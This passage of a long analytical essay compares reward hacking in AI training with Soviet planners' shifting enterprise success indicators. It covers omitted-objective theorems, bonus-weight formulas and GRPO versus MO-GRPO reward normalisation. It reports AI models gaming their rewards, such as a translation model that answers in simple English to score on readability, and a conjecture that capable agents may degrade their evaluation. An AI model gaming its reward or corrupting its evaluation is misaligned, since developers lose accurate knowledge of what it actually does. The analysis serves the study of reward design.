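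The example also shows a problem with the distortion index. Wang and Huang treat an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort and an index below 1 as a sign of too little. Suppose the reward measures only correctness and gives it a weight of 0.9. The index for correctness is then 0.92, which they would read as too little effort, but the assistant spends 2.74 of its 3 units on correctness when the ideal is 1. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities.

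### What the fixed budget assumes

In this model the assistant always spends exactly 3 units of effort, so any effort it adds to clarity must come from correctness or security. If the new reward also increased its total effort, security might not suffer, but the total would have to rise from 3 to about 5.7 to keep security at 0.33. A smaller increase would be enough if work on clarity also improved security, for instance because clear code makes security flaws easier to spot. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the effect.

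The fixed budget also means that a reward that measures nothing works as well as one that measures all three qualities. With nothing measured, each quality has an effective weight of 0.2, so the assistant divides its effort equally and achieves the full 3. This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage. It makes some sense for an agent that already has the right aims and will work without a reward, but much less for one that needs the reward to learn the task.

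This result matters for Wang and Huang's claim that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain more tools. They reason that every tool adds a quality of its own and may add another for each tool it can be combined with. If all pairs interact, 10 tools produce 55 qualities and 100 tools produce 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools, but only 10 per cent with 100. To keep up, the number of checks would have to grow with the square of the number of tools.

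The arithmetic is right, but it gives every quality equal weight. Suppose the 4,950 interactions between 100 tools account for 10 per cent of the value of the agent's work. An evaluation of the 100 individual tools would then cover 2 per cent of the qualities but 90 per cent of the value.

Lower coverage also does not necessarily mean a larger loss. Suppose an agent has 100 equally valuable qualities, with λ and the reward weights as in the coding example. In the worst case, the reward measures about one quality in six, and the agent achieves 75 per cent of the best possible total. As coverage falls further, the loss shrinks, and the agent achieves 93 per cent when the reward measures only one quality. Wang and Huang's claim requires the loss to keep growing as coverage falls, which their earlier theorem does not establish.

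The claim would be more plausible if developers put more weight on the remaining measures as coverage fell. In the example with 100 qualities, raising the weight on the one measured quality from 1 to 100 would cut the total from 93 to 12 per cent of the best possible. Heavy weight on a narrow measure can therefore be very damaging, even though low coverage alone need not be.

Wang and Huang also consider using one evaluator to judge the agent's whole performance. They object that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, so nearly everything remains unmeasured. Yet in the coding example, the reward for all three qualities is also a single score, and it produces the best result. A single score is enough if it responds to every quality in the right proportion, but an evaluator that does this is difficult to build in practice.

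They propose testing their claim by giving the same model more tools and seeing whether it does worse on qualities the evaluation doesn't measure. This is a sensible test, but they have not run it. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will degrade the evaluation itself.

### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked what happens when an agent keeps optimising an objective that omits something its designer cares about. One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer values four attributes equally: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality,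 which are easier to measure than community well-being.

Say the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. It trades diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement quality. At first this helps, because the designer has plenty of what the system is giving up. The total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the rewarded score can still go up, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

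If the designer adds diversity to the reward, the system ends with about 5.8 units of each rewarded attribute, for a total of 17.3. The extra objective reduces the final loss from 5.9 to 2.7, but the system still gives up all well-being, the one attribute left unrewarded.

In this example the harm stops there, because pushing well-being below zero would free no more space or attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied cases where the agent can keep gaining by making an omitted attribute worse. They proved that, under their conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits even one attribute will eventually push the designer's utility below any given level. Adding objectives doesn't prevent this unless the list becomes complete.

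The theorem assumes that the designer always wants more of every attribute and that each attribute uses up some shared resource. It also assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or worse for the designer. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and the agent must maximize the rewarded score. If an omitted attribute can fall only a little, or if training stops early, the loss may be small. The theorem also doesn't specify how soon the harm begins.

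Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two solutions. One is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any gain in the rewarded score would then be a real gain, as long as the reward values the listed attributes correctly. But the agent would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

The other way is to keep changing the objective so that it always rewards the attributes that would bring the most benefit for the resources they use. At the start of the recommendation example, a little more revenue is worth seven times as much, per unit of resource, as a little more diversity. Once all four attributes equal 5, a little more of any of them is worth the same per unit of resource, and the designer should stop the system. This approach guarantees an improvement only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how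 often the designer checks on it. If the agent might destroy something valuable to gain almost nothing, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

Combining the two methods gives the strongest result. The designer rewards only two attributes at a time, the ones worth most and least per unit of resource, while the agent holds everything else fixed. By repeatedly choosing a new pair, the designer can guide the agent to the best possible outcome. But to choose each pair, the designer has to know how much every attribute matters at that step, including community well-being, which was left out because it was hard to measure.

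## How Soviet planners added, cut and restored indicators, 1965 to 1979

Soviet planners kept changing what they rewarded, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, but they did so only every few years and had to guess which neglected quality mattered most. Between 1965 and 1979 they changed the main success indicator twice, dropped several others and later brought some of those back.

### How gross output came to decide managers' pay

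An enterprise's plan contained many targets, but Granick concludes that from 1940 to 1965 a manager's expected lifetime earnings depended almost entirely on the target for gross output. Rapid promotions and demotions in the 1930s had let superiors reward whatever they cared about at the time, but careers slowed after 1940. The purges had put young executives into directors' posts, and ministries largely stopped demoting them for poor results. By 1962 most directors of Leningrad's leading enterprises had apparently held their posts for more than 15 years.

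Without the prospect of promotion, managers' earnings depended on their bonuses and on how well the factory performed with the workers it could attract. Both depended on gross output, because bonuses were tied to it and the wage fund that paid the workers grew with it.

Granick thinks gross output was a sensible indicator in the 1930s. After watching Algerian industry expand at a similar speed, he judged that a Soviet ministry did well if it knew its total output and number of employees within a month or two, and that it could not get prompt, accurate figures for costs and materials. In principle the plan also fixed each factory's inputs, so making as much as possible from them was roughly what the planners wanted.

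Gross output became a worse proxy as the economy changed. In the 1930s factories could draw on surplus labour from the countryside, so it hardly mattered that gross output encouraged them to hire freely. By the 1950s labour was scarcer, and factories made more kinds of product and had to update them more often. Planners tried two small fixes to managers' bonuses. From 1959 they tied part of the bonuses to cutting costs, which apparently achieved little, and from 1960 to 1964 they made bonuses a much smaller share of pay. Granick suggests they may have hoped that weaker incentives would do less harm. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, weakening incentives is also the right choice when a bonus draws effort away from work that nobody can measure.

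Economists were already describing the problem in the 1950s. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), Joseph Berliner interviewed emigrants who had worked in Soviet industry. They told him how managers hid part of their factory's capacity to get easier plans, then met those plans by neglecting quality and the planned mix of products. Alec Nove argued in *The Problem of "Success Indicators" in Soviet Industry* (1958) that every measure of output had its own bias, with targets in tons favouring heavy goods and targets in rubles favouring expensive materials. János Kornai studied Hungarian light industry for *Overcentralization in Economic Administration* (published in English in 1959) and found that managers received many compulsory targets but concentrated on the few that affected their bonuses, above all the value of production.

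The 1965 reform mostly cut the number of targets and introduced a better main indicator, instead of attaching bonuses to more of the neglected targets.

### Kosygin's shorter list

Public debate about the reform began in September 1962, when *Pravda* published "Plan, profit, bonus" by Evsei Liberman, a professor from Kharkov. In *Three attempts at market reform of the Soviet economy*, Baydakov and Mau call the discussion that followed unprecedented. Nearly every leading Soviet economist joined in, and many thought Liberman put too much trust in profit.

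In his speech three years later, Kosygin proposed judging enterprises by the goods they sold. A factory that made things nobody wanted would have trouble selling them and would miss its plan. He admitted that sales alone were not enough, because the economy needed particular products, so the plan would still name the most important ones. He expected that list to shrink as contracts between enterprises improved.

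He added profit as an indicator to encourage efficiency, measured both as a total and per ruble of fixed assets. He preferred it to a target for production costs because it also reflected the quantity, range and quality of a factory's output.

The same thinking shaped his proposals on labour. Enterprises had been receiving four labour targets from above: productivity, number of employees, average wages and the wage fund. Kosygin said experience had shown that this discouraged managers from finding their own ways to raise productivity. He kept only the wage fund, to stop people's pay from outrunning the supply of things to buy. That left these indicators for superiors to set:

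- the volume of sales
- the main products
- the wage fund
- total profit and profitability
- payments to and from the state budget

Superiors would also keep setting targets for centrally funded investment, new technology, and supplies of materials and equipment. The enterprise would plan everything else. Baydakov and Mau estimate that the reform cut the number of centrally set indicators by a factor of about 3.5. Kushnirsky points out that enterprises and ministries still had to calculate the figures that were no longer compulsory targets, so the reform cut paperwork by less.

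The reform also introduced a capital charge, which enterprises paid to the state out of profit for the buildings, machines and stocks they used. A wasteful enterprise would therefore have less left for bonuses. Kushnirsky thought this had no chance of working. After paying the charge and bonuses, a successful enterprise had to give the state its remaining profit, which was large and sometimes 8 to 10 times the charge. If a manager reduced the charge by saving capital, most of the savings went to the state anyway. The charge did affect failing enterprises, but the state gave them assistance. In effect, the planners had added a term to the reward with a weight close to zero.

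### What sales revenue rewarded

The sales indicator could improve quality only if customers could refuse bad goods, and according to Kushnirsky they seldom could. A factory that complained about a poor delivery risked offending a supplier it would need again, and without supplies it would miss its own plan, so it accepted whatever terms suited the supplier. Every year a state arbitration committee examined thousands of complaints about broken contracts, and the injured party was always the buyer.

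Shops formally bought consumer goods from factories, but in practice the state supply system delivered the goods whether or not shoppers wanted them. A factory could therefore sell a coat to a shop and count it towards the plan before any shopper had seen it. Unwanted goods still sat on shelves for years, as they had when Kosygin made his speech.

Managers also learned to favour products that used a lot of materials, energy and parts from other factories. Prices included the cost of these inputs, so a factory could beat its target in rubles while making fewer goods than planned. Machine-building plants benefited most. Planners responded by gradually lengthening the list of products whose output they fixed in physical units, a list Kosygin had hoped to shorten.

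Judging factories by sales stopped them from getting credit for unfinished goods but left in place an older bias toward expensive materials. This looks like displacement of gaming from half-made goods to expensive materials, but gross output had also counted materials and bought-in parts, and Nove had described the same bias seven years before the reform. Granick treats sales as a close stand-in for gross output. The bias may still have grown after 1965, because the reform also dropped the cost target and shortened the product list, which had both limited what a factory could choose to make.

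Producers of electricity and gas could raise sales more simply, by getting their customers, which were other state enterprises, to take more energy. They pushed hardest towards the end of the year, when they were in danger of missing the plan. Kushnirsky says that much of the extra energy was wasted. Planners acted only after the world energy crisis, when they abolished sales as an indicator in both industries in 1974 and 1975. This removed that reason to push energy on customers. Kushnirsky doesn't put a figure on the waste, so we can't tell how much the change saved.

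He also explains why planners didn't simply rely on profit, as some Western economists suggested they should. Enterprises judged by profit tended to make expensive goods. Profitability also varied greatly for reasons outside a manager's control. In the garment industry, the best enterprises were about four times as profitable as the worst.

### Productivity and quality return to the plan

Kosygin had expected enterprises to raise labour productivity once they no longer had a target for it, but within a few years planners were disappointed. An enterprise could increase its sales by spending more on materials, or on wages if it stayed within its limit, and its bonus fund would still grow. In 1973 planners made labour productivity growth a compulsory target again.

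Restrictions on layoffs and pay probably contributed too, alongside the missing target. At first the reform had encouraged some enterprises to employ fewer people and pay them more. Then party officials opposed the layoffs, the Central Committee took control of the process, and planners restricted average pay more tightly. An enterprise that could neither dismiss workers nor raise wages had little to gain from higher productivity. Kushnirsky himself says enterprises avoided ambitious productivity targets because of these restrictions.

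The restored target was a ratio, so it did not cap the number of employees. If a factory had to raise productivity by 5 per cent but raised output by 10 per cent, it could meet the target and still take on almost 5 per cent more people. Planners therefore added separate limits on employment in Moscow and Leningrad, where they were trying to restrict the population.

The productivity ratio was also flawed. Enterprises divided the gross value of output, which included purchased materials and parts, by the number of employees. If a tractor factory stopped building its own engines and bought them instead, it would need fewer workers for each tractor, but the full value of the engine would still count as its output. Its measured productivity would rise even if nobody worked any better. The 1973 fix thus discouraged factories from using extra workers but gave them another reason to use extra materials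 and parts.

Costs were rising as well, and several Gosplan specialists wrote memos urging a return to compulsory cost targets. Their superiors had good reason to refuse, because new and better products often cost more to make and a cost target would have discouraged them. The leadership had also declared 1971 to 1975 the five-year plan of quality. Planners instead set more norms for how much material, energy and equipment each kind of production should use. To apply these norms, they had to know how much of each product the factories would make, so they added output targets in physical units for more and more products.

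The plan of quality did not improve quality. From 1976 planners added another indicator, the share of an enterprise's output that officials had placed in the high-quality category. Kosygin had called for state certification of quality in 1965, and products that passed could carry a special seal. The share of such goods had influenced bonuses since the rule changes of 1973, and now it was also a plan target. Kushnirsky concluded that the changes of the 1970s as a whole made no difference, because enterprises still met their targets only in form.

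### Normative net output

A decree of July 1979 replaced sales as the main indicator for bonuses with labour productivity and the share of high-quality products. For most industries, it also made net output the numerator in the productivity ratio. Net output excludes the materials and parts that a factory buys from others, so a factory could no longer look more productive by using more expensive steel or bought-in engines.

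Enterprises were not used to calculating net output. When some of them tried it, they had trouble deciding how much of their overheads belonged to each product. Planners therefore fixed a norm in advance for every product. An enterprise multiplied the quantity of each product by its norm and added up the results, just as it had previously done with prices. Kushnirsky gives the norm for one unit of a product as

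N = W × (1 + K) + P

where W is the wages of the production workers who make it. K is the ratio of the salaries of managers and other staff to those wages. P is a standard profit, which planners calculated as a fixed percentage of all costs other than materials. The norm that went into the plan was usually somewhat lower than N.

In this invented example, one factory can make two machines. K is 0.5, the standard profit is 20 per cent, and pay is the only cost apart from materials. The price is the sum of materials, pay and profit.

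| Rubles per machine | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 700 | 100 |
| Production workers' wages | 100 | 300 |
| Other salaries | 50 | 150 |
| Standard profit | 30 | 90 |
| Net output norm | 180 | 540 |
| Price | 880 | 640 |

Machine A counts for more than machine B under a sales target, but B counts for three times as much as A under normative net output. Kushnirsky predicted that enterprises would therefore choose labour-intensive goods, even though the decree also limited how many people they could employ.

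The example suggests this would happen only under certain conditions. Each ruble of production wages adds 1.80 rubles to net output, whichever machine the workers make. If everyone is already busy, the factory gains nothing by moving people from A to B. It gains if some workers are idle and materials are short, because B gives them more work per ruble of materials. It also gains if B takes less work than the norm allows. Soviet factories commonly kept spare workers, so the prediction was reasonable.

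This was still a prediction when Kushnirsky wrote his study in 1981, and it may never have been properly tested. The American economist Ed Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, described the 1979 decree as "virtually stillborn".

Fixed norms also weakened the measure in a way that Kushnirsky doesn't discuss. If the factory builds machine A with 600 rubles' worth of materials, its true net output rises by 100 rubles, but its normative net output stays at 180 because the norm doesn't depend on what the factory spent. The indicator no longer rewarded waste, but any reward for saving materials had to come from elsewhere, such as profit.

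Planners also had to keep changing the norms during the year as factories added and dropped products. The coal, oil and gas industries kept gross output as their measure, on the grounds that they used no raw materials from other industries.

### Counting the indicators

The 1979 decree officially based bonuses on two indicators, productivity and the share of high-quality goods, but Kushnirsky counted five. He treated productivity as two indicators because it is the ratio of net output to the number of employees. The share of high-quality goods was the third. Profit was the fourth, because the bonus fund was a percentage of it. Deliveries were the fifth, because an enterprise that failed to deliver what it had promised received a lower percentage. The decree also mentioned savings in materials and lower costs as possible criteria, and in mining and oil the growth of physical output mattered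 most.

In a December 1977 paper subtitled *The Ceaseless Search for Panaceas*, CIA analysts found more than 500 targets for efficiency and product quality in the national plan, and officials had to report on all of them. Noren reprints extracts from the paper in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance*.

| What was counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Labour targets set from above for an enterprise | Before the 1965 reform | 4 |
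| | After the 1965 reform | 1 |
| Products with centrally planned output | 1963–64 | About 4,000 |
| | 1968–70 | About 2,700 |
| | 1981 | About 4,000 |
| Efficiency and quality targets in the national plan | 1976–80 | Over 500 |
| Indicators behind the bonus fund | 1979 decree, officially | 2 |
| | 1979 decree, by Kushnirsky's count | 5 |

These figures measure different things. A factory made only a few of the 4,000 products, so the national list is a poor guide to how many targets one director had to meet. Most of the 500 efficiency and quality targets may never have affected anyone's pay. The count of products is the best evidence that planners reversed their cuts, because it follows one quantity through the whole period. It fell by about a third after the reform and had returned to its original level by 1981.

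The CIA analysts described a similar course at the enterprise level. The reform cut the number of targets sharply but kept all the important ones. Formal rule changes then added targets for productivity, quality and the fulfilment of contracts, and the ministries set many more on their own initiative. Another CIA paper in Noren's collection, from 1987, reports that ministries added targets early in both the 1965 and 1979 reforms to regain control over their enterprises. Some of the growth in indicators therefore came from a struggle over who would run the factories and had little to do with repairing a faulty measure.

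### The treadmill of reforms

In 1979 Gertrude Schroeder, an American specialist on the Soviet economy, called the sequence a "treadmill of reforms". Kushnirsky describes it from the inside. Planners would present a new indicator as a remedy. After some time its faults became obvious, specialists wrote memos about them, and economic journals might publish articles. A few years later the planners changed the indicator, and the process began again. They seldom discussed the faults beforehand, partly because they always had to appear to be improving something. Many did their best, but they could not propose a different economic system, so they proposed a different indicator and hoped it would have fewer faults.

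Some researchers tried to end the cycle of adding and cutting indicators by finding one universal measure. In the late 1960s Gosplan began investigating how to tell whether an enterprise's plan was demanding enough, and Kushnirsky's institute did much of the work. One proposal multiplied labour productivity by the share of capacity in use, and another took the square root of their sum. Gosplan ordered trial calculations several times, but none of the formulas proved usable. In 1980, after more than ten years, Gosplan instructed officials to pick one or two measures from a familiar list of capacity use, productivity, product quality and cost.

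Hewett thought Schroeder's image of a treadmill was apt but incomplete, because Western economists were on it too, recommending reform year after year to no effect. He attributed the failures mainly to the ministries and to prices, rather than to the choice of indicators. Ministries still had to meet quantity targets and had great influence over their enterprises, so they would press them for quantity whatever indicators the enterprises were given. Prices did not reflect what customers wanted, so enterprises could not safely make their own decisions even when they were free to. Hewett concluded that reforms which changed only one part of this system would normally fail.

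The CIA analysts of 1977 were just as sceptical. They thought planners would keep revising the success indicators, with trivial benefits as long as rewards depended on fulfilling a plan, whatever it measured. They expected each enterprise to put its own targets before its customers, who could not switch suppliers.

Baydakov and Mau put more weight on politics. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Communist Party, feared that even limited economic freedom would lead to chaos, and the ministries resisted the reform out of self-interest as well as conviction. Kosygin later said that Gosplan and the Ministry of Finance had ruined the reform. If opposition did ruin it, the shorter list of 1965 was never properly tested, and its failure is weak evidence that enterprises need more indicators. Kushnirsky accepted that officials had been reluctant but did not think this was the main problem. Managers controlled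 enormous resources and lost nothing of their own when they wasted them, and he believed that no set of bonuses could make up for that.

The clearest dissent comes from Granick, who judged in 1978 that the new bonus system had achieved one of its aims. For the first time, planners used several indicators to set bonuses and fixed the weight of each in advance, so they could steer managers towards the balance they wanted between output, inputs and quality. Managers also had more reason to pay attention, because bonuses rose from 8.9 per cent of the earnings of managerial and professional staff in 1964 to about 27.5 per cent in 1973. However, Granick argues from the scheme's design and doesn't show that factories' actual mix of output, inputs and quality moved as the planners intended.

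Granick also thought the reform had failed to revive innovation, which planners could not express as a number and build into the bonuses. He found some evidence for this in import figures. In the early 1930s, Soviet industry quickly learned to make machines it had been importing, so the main imports changed from year to year. Granick looked for the same pattern in pipe and chemical equipment after the reform. Their combined share of the machinery, equipment and pipe bought from the West, excluding Finland, stayed at about 32 per cent from 1965 to 1976. This suggests that Soviet factories were slow to master new products, though much of the pipe was for a growing oil and gas industry. Granick thought the record on innovation had been bleak since the 1930s, so the figures do not suggest that the new indicators made it worse.

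All these accounts rely heavily on the judgement of well-informed people. Kushnirsky had worked in the planning system for almost 14 years and warned readers that claims without a reference were his own opinion. None of the accounts compares enterprises under the new indicators with similar enterprises under the old ones, or estimates the total loss from gaming before and after a change.

National statistics can't isolate the effect of the indicators, because too much else was changing. The 1965 reform also returned enterprises from regional councils to central ministries, and in 1967 planners raised the wholesale price of coal by 80 per cent. Baydakov and Mau report that growth sped up in the years after the reform. It later slowed, and by 1978 the economy was using 3.42 rubles of capital for each ruble of national income, up from 2.96 in 1970. Hewett points out that the workforce was growing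 more slowly over these decades and that oil and minerals were becoming harder to extract. Growth could have slowed for those reasons even with perfect indicators.

The closest thing to an experiment was at a chemical plant in Shchekino, south of Moscow. From 1967 the ministry let the plant keep its total wage bill if it met its plan with fewer people, so those who stayed could earn more. In less than two years it shed 853 workers, about a tenth of its staff by Kushnirsky's estimate. Managers evidently knew where they had labour to spare and would give it up when they and their workers gained from it. The Central Committee approved the results and let several other enterprises follow, but only until the early 1970s. Other employers had to take on everyone who left, which Kushnirsky thought possible only in isolated cases.

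## Changing the weights between objectives

The weights determine when an agent gains by trading one objective for another. If a factory's bonus rises by 3 rubles for each unit of quality and 1 ruble for each unit of output, the factory gains by giving up one unit of quality for more than three of output. Raising the weight on quality to 5 means the factory must get more than five units of output to gain, but a factory that can get six will still make the trade.

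Soviet planners began fixing such rates in advance after 1965, when they tied the bonus fund to several indicators. AI developers have always had to write their weights down, but those may not be the weights that matter in training.

### A formula for the bonus fund

Kushnirsky takes a general version of the bonus rules from a book by Joseph Berliner. With slightly changed symbols, it is

B = B5 + W0 × [kV × (V − V5) + kP × (P − P5) + kL × (L − L5)]

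- B is the bonus fund in the enterprise's annual plan, and B5 is the fund that its five-year plan had set for the same year.
- W0 is the enterprise's total wage bill in the last year before the five-year plan began.
- V, P and L are the annual plan's targets for growth in the value of output, the profit rate and growth in labour productivity.
- V5, P5 and L5 are the five-year plan's targets for the same three things in that year.
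- kV, kP and kL are the weights.

Each bracket compares one plan with another, so an enterprise increased its bonus fund by accepting an annual target higher than the five-year plan required. Penalties for failing to fulfil the annual plan were separate.

In this invented example, the five-year plan sets output growth of 6 per cent, productivity growth of 5 per cent and a bonus fund of 200,000 rubles. W0 is 2 million rubles, kV is 0.5 and kL is 0.8. The factory adopts an annual plan with output growth of 9 per cent, productivity growth of 4 per cent and an unchanged profit rate. It loses 2,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 16,000 rubles for falling one percentage point short on productivity, and gains 2,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 30,000 rubles for exceeding the output target by three points. The fund grows to 214,000 rubles, although the factory has missed its five-year productivity target. With productivity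 growing 4 per cent, the factory could reach 9 per cent output growth by hiring about 5 per cent more people, if its wage fund allowed.

Planners could remove the gain by raising kL to 1.5. But a point of productivity growth would then be worth three points of output growth, and a factory could gain by cutting output growth from 6 to 4 per cent and raising productivity growth from 5 to 6 per cent.

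This kind of compensation is harmless if the planners would have accepted the exchange themselves, but it becomes gaming when the weights overstate the value of the extra output.

In practice, the rules varied a good deal. In the garment industry, sales growth depended on the price and quality of the fabric, so planners based the bonus fund on total sales instead. Some coal enterprises had no sales growth, and planners calculated special prices for coal just to guarantee a minimum bonus fund. Rates for meeting the same target also changed substantially over time, so few directors probably faced a stable exchange rate between targets for long.

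### Thirty other ways to earn a bonus

Planners tried to block one form of compensation directly. A factory that delivered too little to some customers could still reach its sales target by delivering extra to others. Under a method developed in 1976 and 1977, the extra deliveries no longer counted:

credited sales = planned sales − underdeliveries

Suppose a factory planned to sell 10 million rubles' worth of goods, delivered 1 million too much to some customers and 0.8 million too little to others. Its actual sales were 10.2 million, but it got credit for 9.2 million.

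Planners used this method to cut bonus funds by 128 million rubles in 1979, but Kushnirsky reports that deliveries hardly changed. Plans, product mixes and delivery terms were revised so often that planners had trouble telling real violations from those that existed only on paper.

Managers could also offset penalties with money from about 30 special bonus funds, which rewarded achievements in various areas. A 1974 Soviet planning journal article that Kushnirsky found unusually frank described managers recovering fines for missing the plan in this way. For a manager, an indicator's weight was therefore its effect on his total bonuses, and doubling a penalty in the main formula might cost him much less than planners expected.

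### Did the weights steer managers?

Granick believed that the weights let planners steer managers among measured goals. In a conference draft, he described the weights as shadow prices, which are values that planners attach to things without a market price. The published version of the draft is his chapter on the Soviet incentive system in Guroff and Carstensen's *Entrepreneurship in Imperial Russia and the Soviet Union* (1983).

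Kushnirsky wrote that when one indicator gained influence over the bonus fund, results on the others got worse. Economists had proposed combining the indicators with suitable weights, but he thought such weights could be found only in theory.

Granick and Kushnirsky can both be partly right. If results on neglected indicators got worse when planners favoured another one, managers were responding to the weights, as Granick believed. But to get the mix of results they wanted, planners also had to know which weights would produce it, and Kushnirsky's account suggests that they didn't. Granick's bonus figures also end in 1973, while Kushnirsky had seen several more rounds of changes.

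The two accounts conflict if Granick meant that factories reached the desired balance, but he did not show that they did. The safer conclusion is that changing the weights changed managers' behavior, though often not in the way planners wanted.

Granick's own figures on workers' pay support the same conclusion. In 1970 manual workers received about 85 per cent of their income from the wage fund, and perhaps only 5 per cent of that depended on any result other than gross output. Because directors still needed to attract good workers, gross output kept a large weight that did not appear in the managers' bonus formula.

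### The trouble with rewarding innovation

Since planners could not measure innovation, the most they managed, according to Granick, was to reduce the bonus that managers lost by innovating.

Schroeder (1989), in *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies*, explains where that loss came from. Managers lost a lot if they fell slightly short of an output target, gained a sizeable bonus for meeting it and got little more for exceeding it. Installing a new machine meant stopping the production line, which put the target at risk, and the special bonuses for innovation were too small to offset that risk. Suppose a director receives 2,000 rubles for meeting the plan and 300 for installing a new machine, and the disruption makes him 20 percentage points more likely to miss the plan. Installing the machine would earn him 300 rubles but reduce his expected plan bonus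 by 400.

Granick's evidence from imports is weaker than it first appears. The combined share of pipe and chemical equipment in equipment imports from the West held steady, but their separate shares changed a lot. Chemical equipment fell from an average of 25.1 per cent in 1959–68 to 13.1 per cent in 1969–76, as one would expect if Soviet factories were learning to make it. Pipe rose from 7.9 per cent in 1963–69 to 19.3 per cent in 1970–76. Granick acknowledged that the share of chemical equipment had fallen as expected, but was struck by the lack of any further trend after 1969.

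From 1973, bonuses depended partly on the share of high-quality products, which rewarded innovation indirectly because these were mainly new products. But Schroeder describes how managers under pressure to innovate would make small changes to an old product, classify it as new and raise its price, which also helped them meet output targets in rubles. Giving such a measure more weight could just produce more relabelled goods. She concluded that firms still treated innovation much as before, and that the constant rule changes may have made managers even more cautious.

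Granick thought officials would have done better to judge some results afterwards, as they had in the 1930s. East German administrators still had considerable discretion to decide afterwards what counted as success. A superior who judges in hindsight can reward a useful invention that nobody thought to put in the plan, but he can also be arbitrary, which fixed weights were supposed to prevent.

### How equal weights become unequal

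Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a reward function scores each one. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

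Developers usually add several rewards together and then normalise the total. Suppose a model writes four translations of the same sentence, and the designer gives accuracy and readability a weight of 1 each. The last two columns compare GRPO with a method that normalises each score separately before adding them.

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Advantage, total normalised | Advantage, scores normalised separately |
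|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −1.00 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 0.41 |

GRPO pushes hardest towards D, which is very readable but less accurate. Readability has a standard deviation of 0.14 here and accuracy only 0.05, so readability has almost three times as much influence on the total. Normalising the two scores separately gives them equal influence and favours B.

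Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a general version of this. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals

standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the total

When two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 are added together, their correlations with the total are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

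Ichihara and colleagues present the imbalance as a weakness of GRPO, but the designer's weights contribute to it at least as much. In one of their experiments, a model meant to translate English into easy Japanese learned to reply in simple English. In the printed example, the English reply scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, while a Japanese translation from MO-GRPO scored 0.40 and 0.69. The totals are 1.56 and 1.09, so the English reply was better by the stated reward. Accuracy would have needed almost five times the weight of readability to reverse that.

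Separate normalisation therefore changes the weights automatically, setting each score's weight to 1 divided by its standard deviation. This means a designer doesn't have to adjust for whether a score runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. But how much a score varies is a poor guide to its importance. If a group's translations are all about equally accurate, the method magnifies trivial differences in accuracy until they count as much as large differences in readability.

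### Testing MO-GRPO

The translation experiments are the most informative because Ichihara and colleagues used a judge from outside the training reward. They trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, and two of the three to translate it into Chinese. The rewards were an automatic accuracy score called BLEURT and a readability score. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, compared the results with the untrained model's translations on both accuracy and readability. The comparison also included Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

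This table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model, in per cent. A score of 50 means no improvement.

| Task and model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0 | 69.6 | 88.8 |
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6 | 42.6 | 68.8 |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2 | 28.3 | 71.7 |

MO-GRPO came first every time, and with Llama it turned a clear loss into a clear gain. This is good evidence that better weights can reduce gaming overall, at least as measured by this judge. But the Qwen result for Japanese is odd, because MO-GRPO left that model's two training scores almost unchanged, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8 per cent of the time. Either the translations improved in a way neither score captured, or the judge favoured something other than quality. Ichihara and colleagues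 list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

The gain also depended on there being an exploit to remove. In the Chinese task, 68.7 per cent of the GRPO-trained Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6 per cent under MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for answering in another language, GRPO's figure fell to 1.2 per cent. With that penalty, the judge preferred GRPO's translations 71.5 per cent of the time and MO-GRPO's 74.0 per cent, so most of the difference between the two methods had disappeared.

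In another check, the researchers normalised the scores using fixed averages and standard deviations estimated from older translation data. This worked almost as well as normalising within each group and also avoided the hacking, so the benefit came from putting the scores on a sensible scale.

The other two experiments provide less evidence about gaming. In one, an agent chose repeatedly among 50 options, each with three rewards that contained very different amounts of random noise. The experiment tested whether noise in one reward could drown out the others. MO-GRPO found good options faster than the other two methods, but on average all three rewards ranked the options in the same order, so the agent never had to sacrifice one reward for another.

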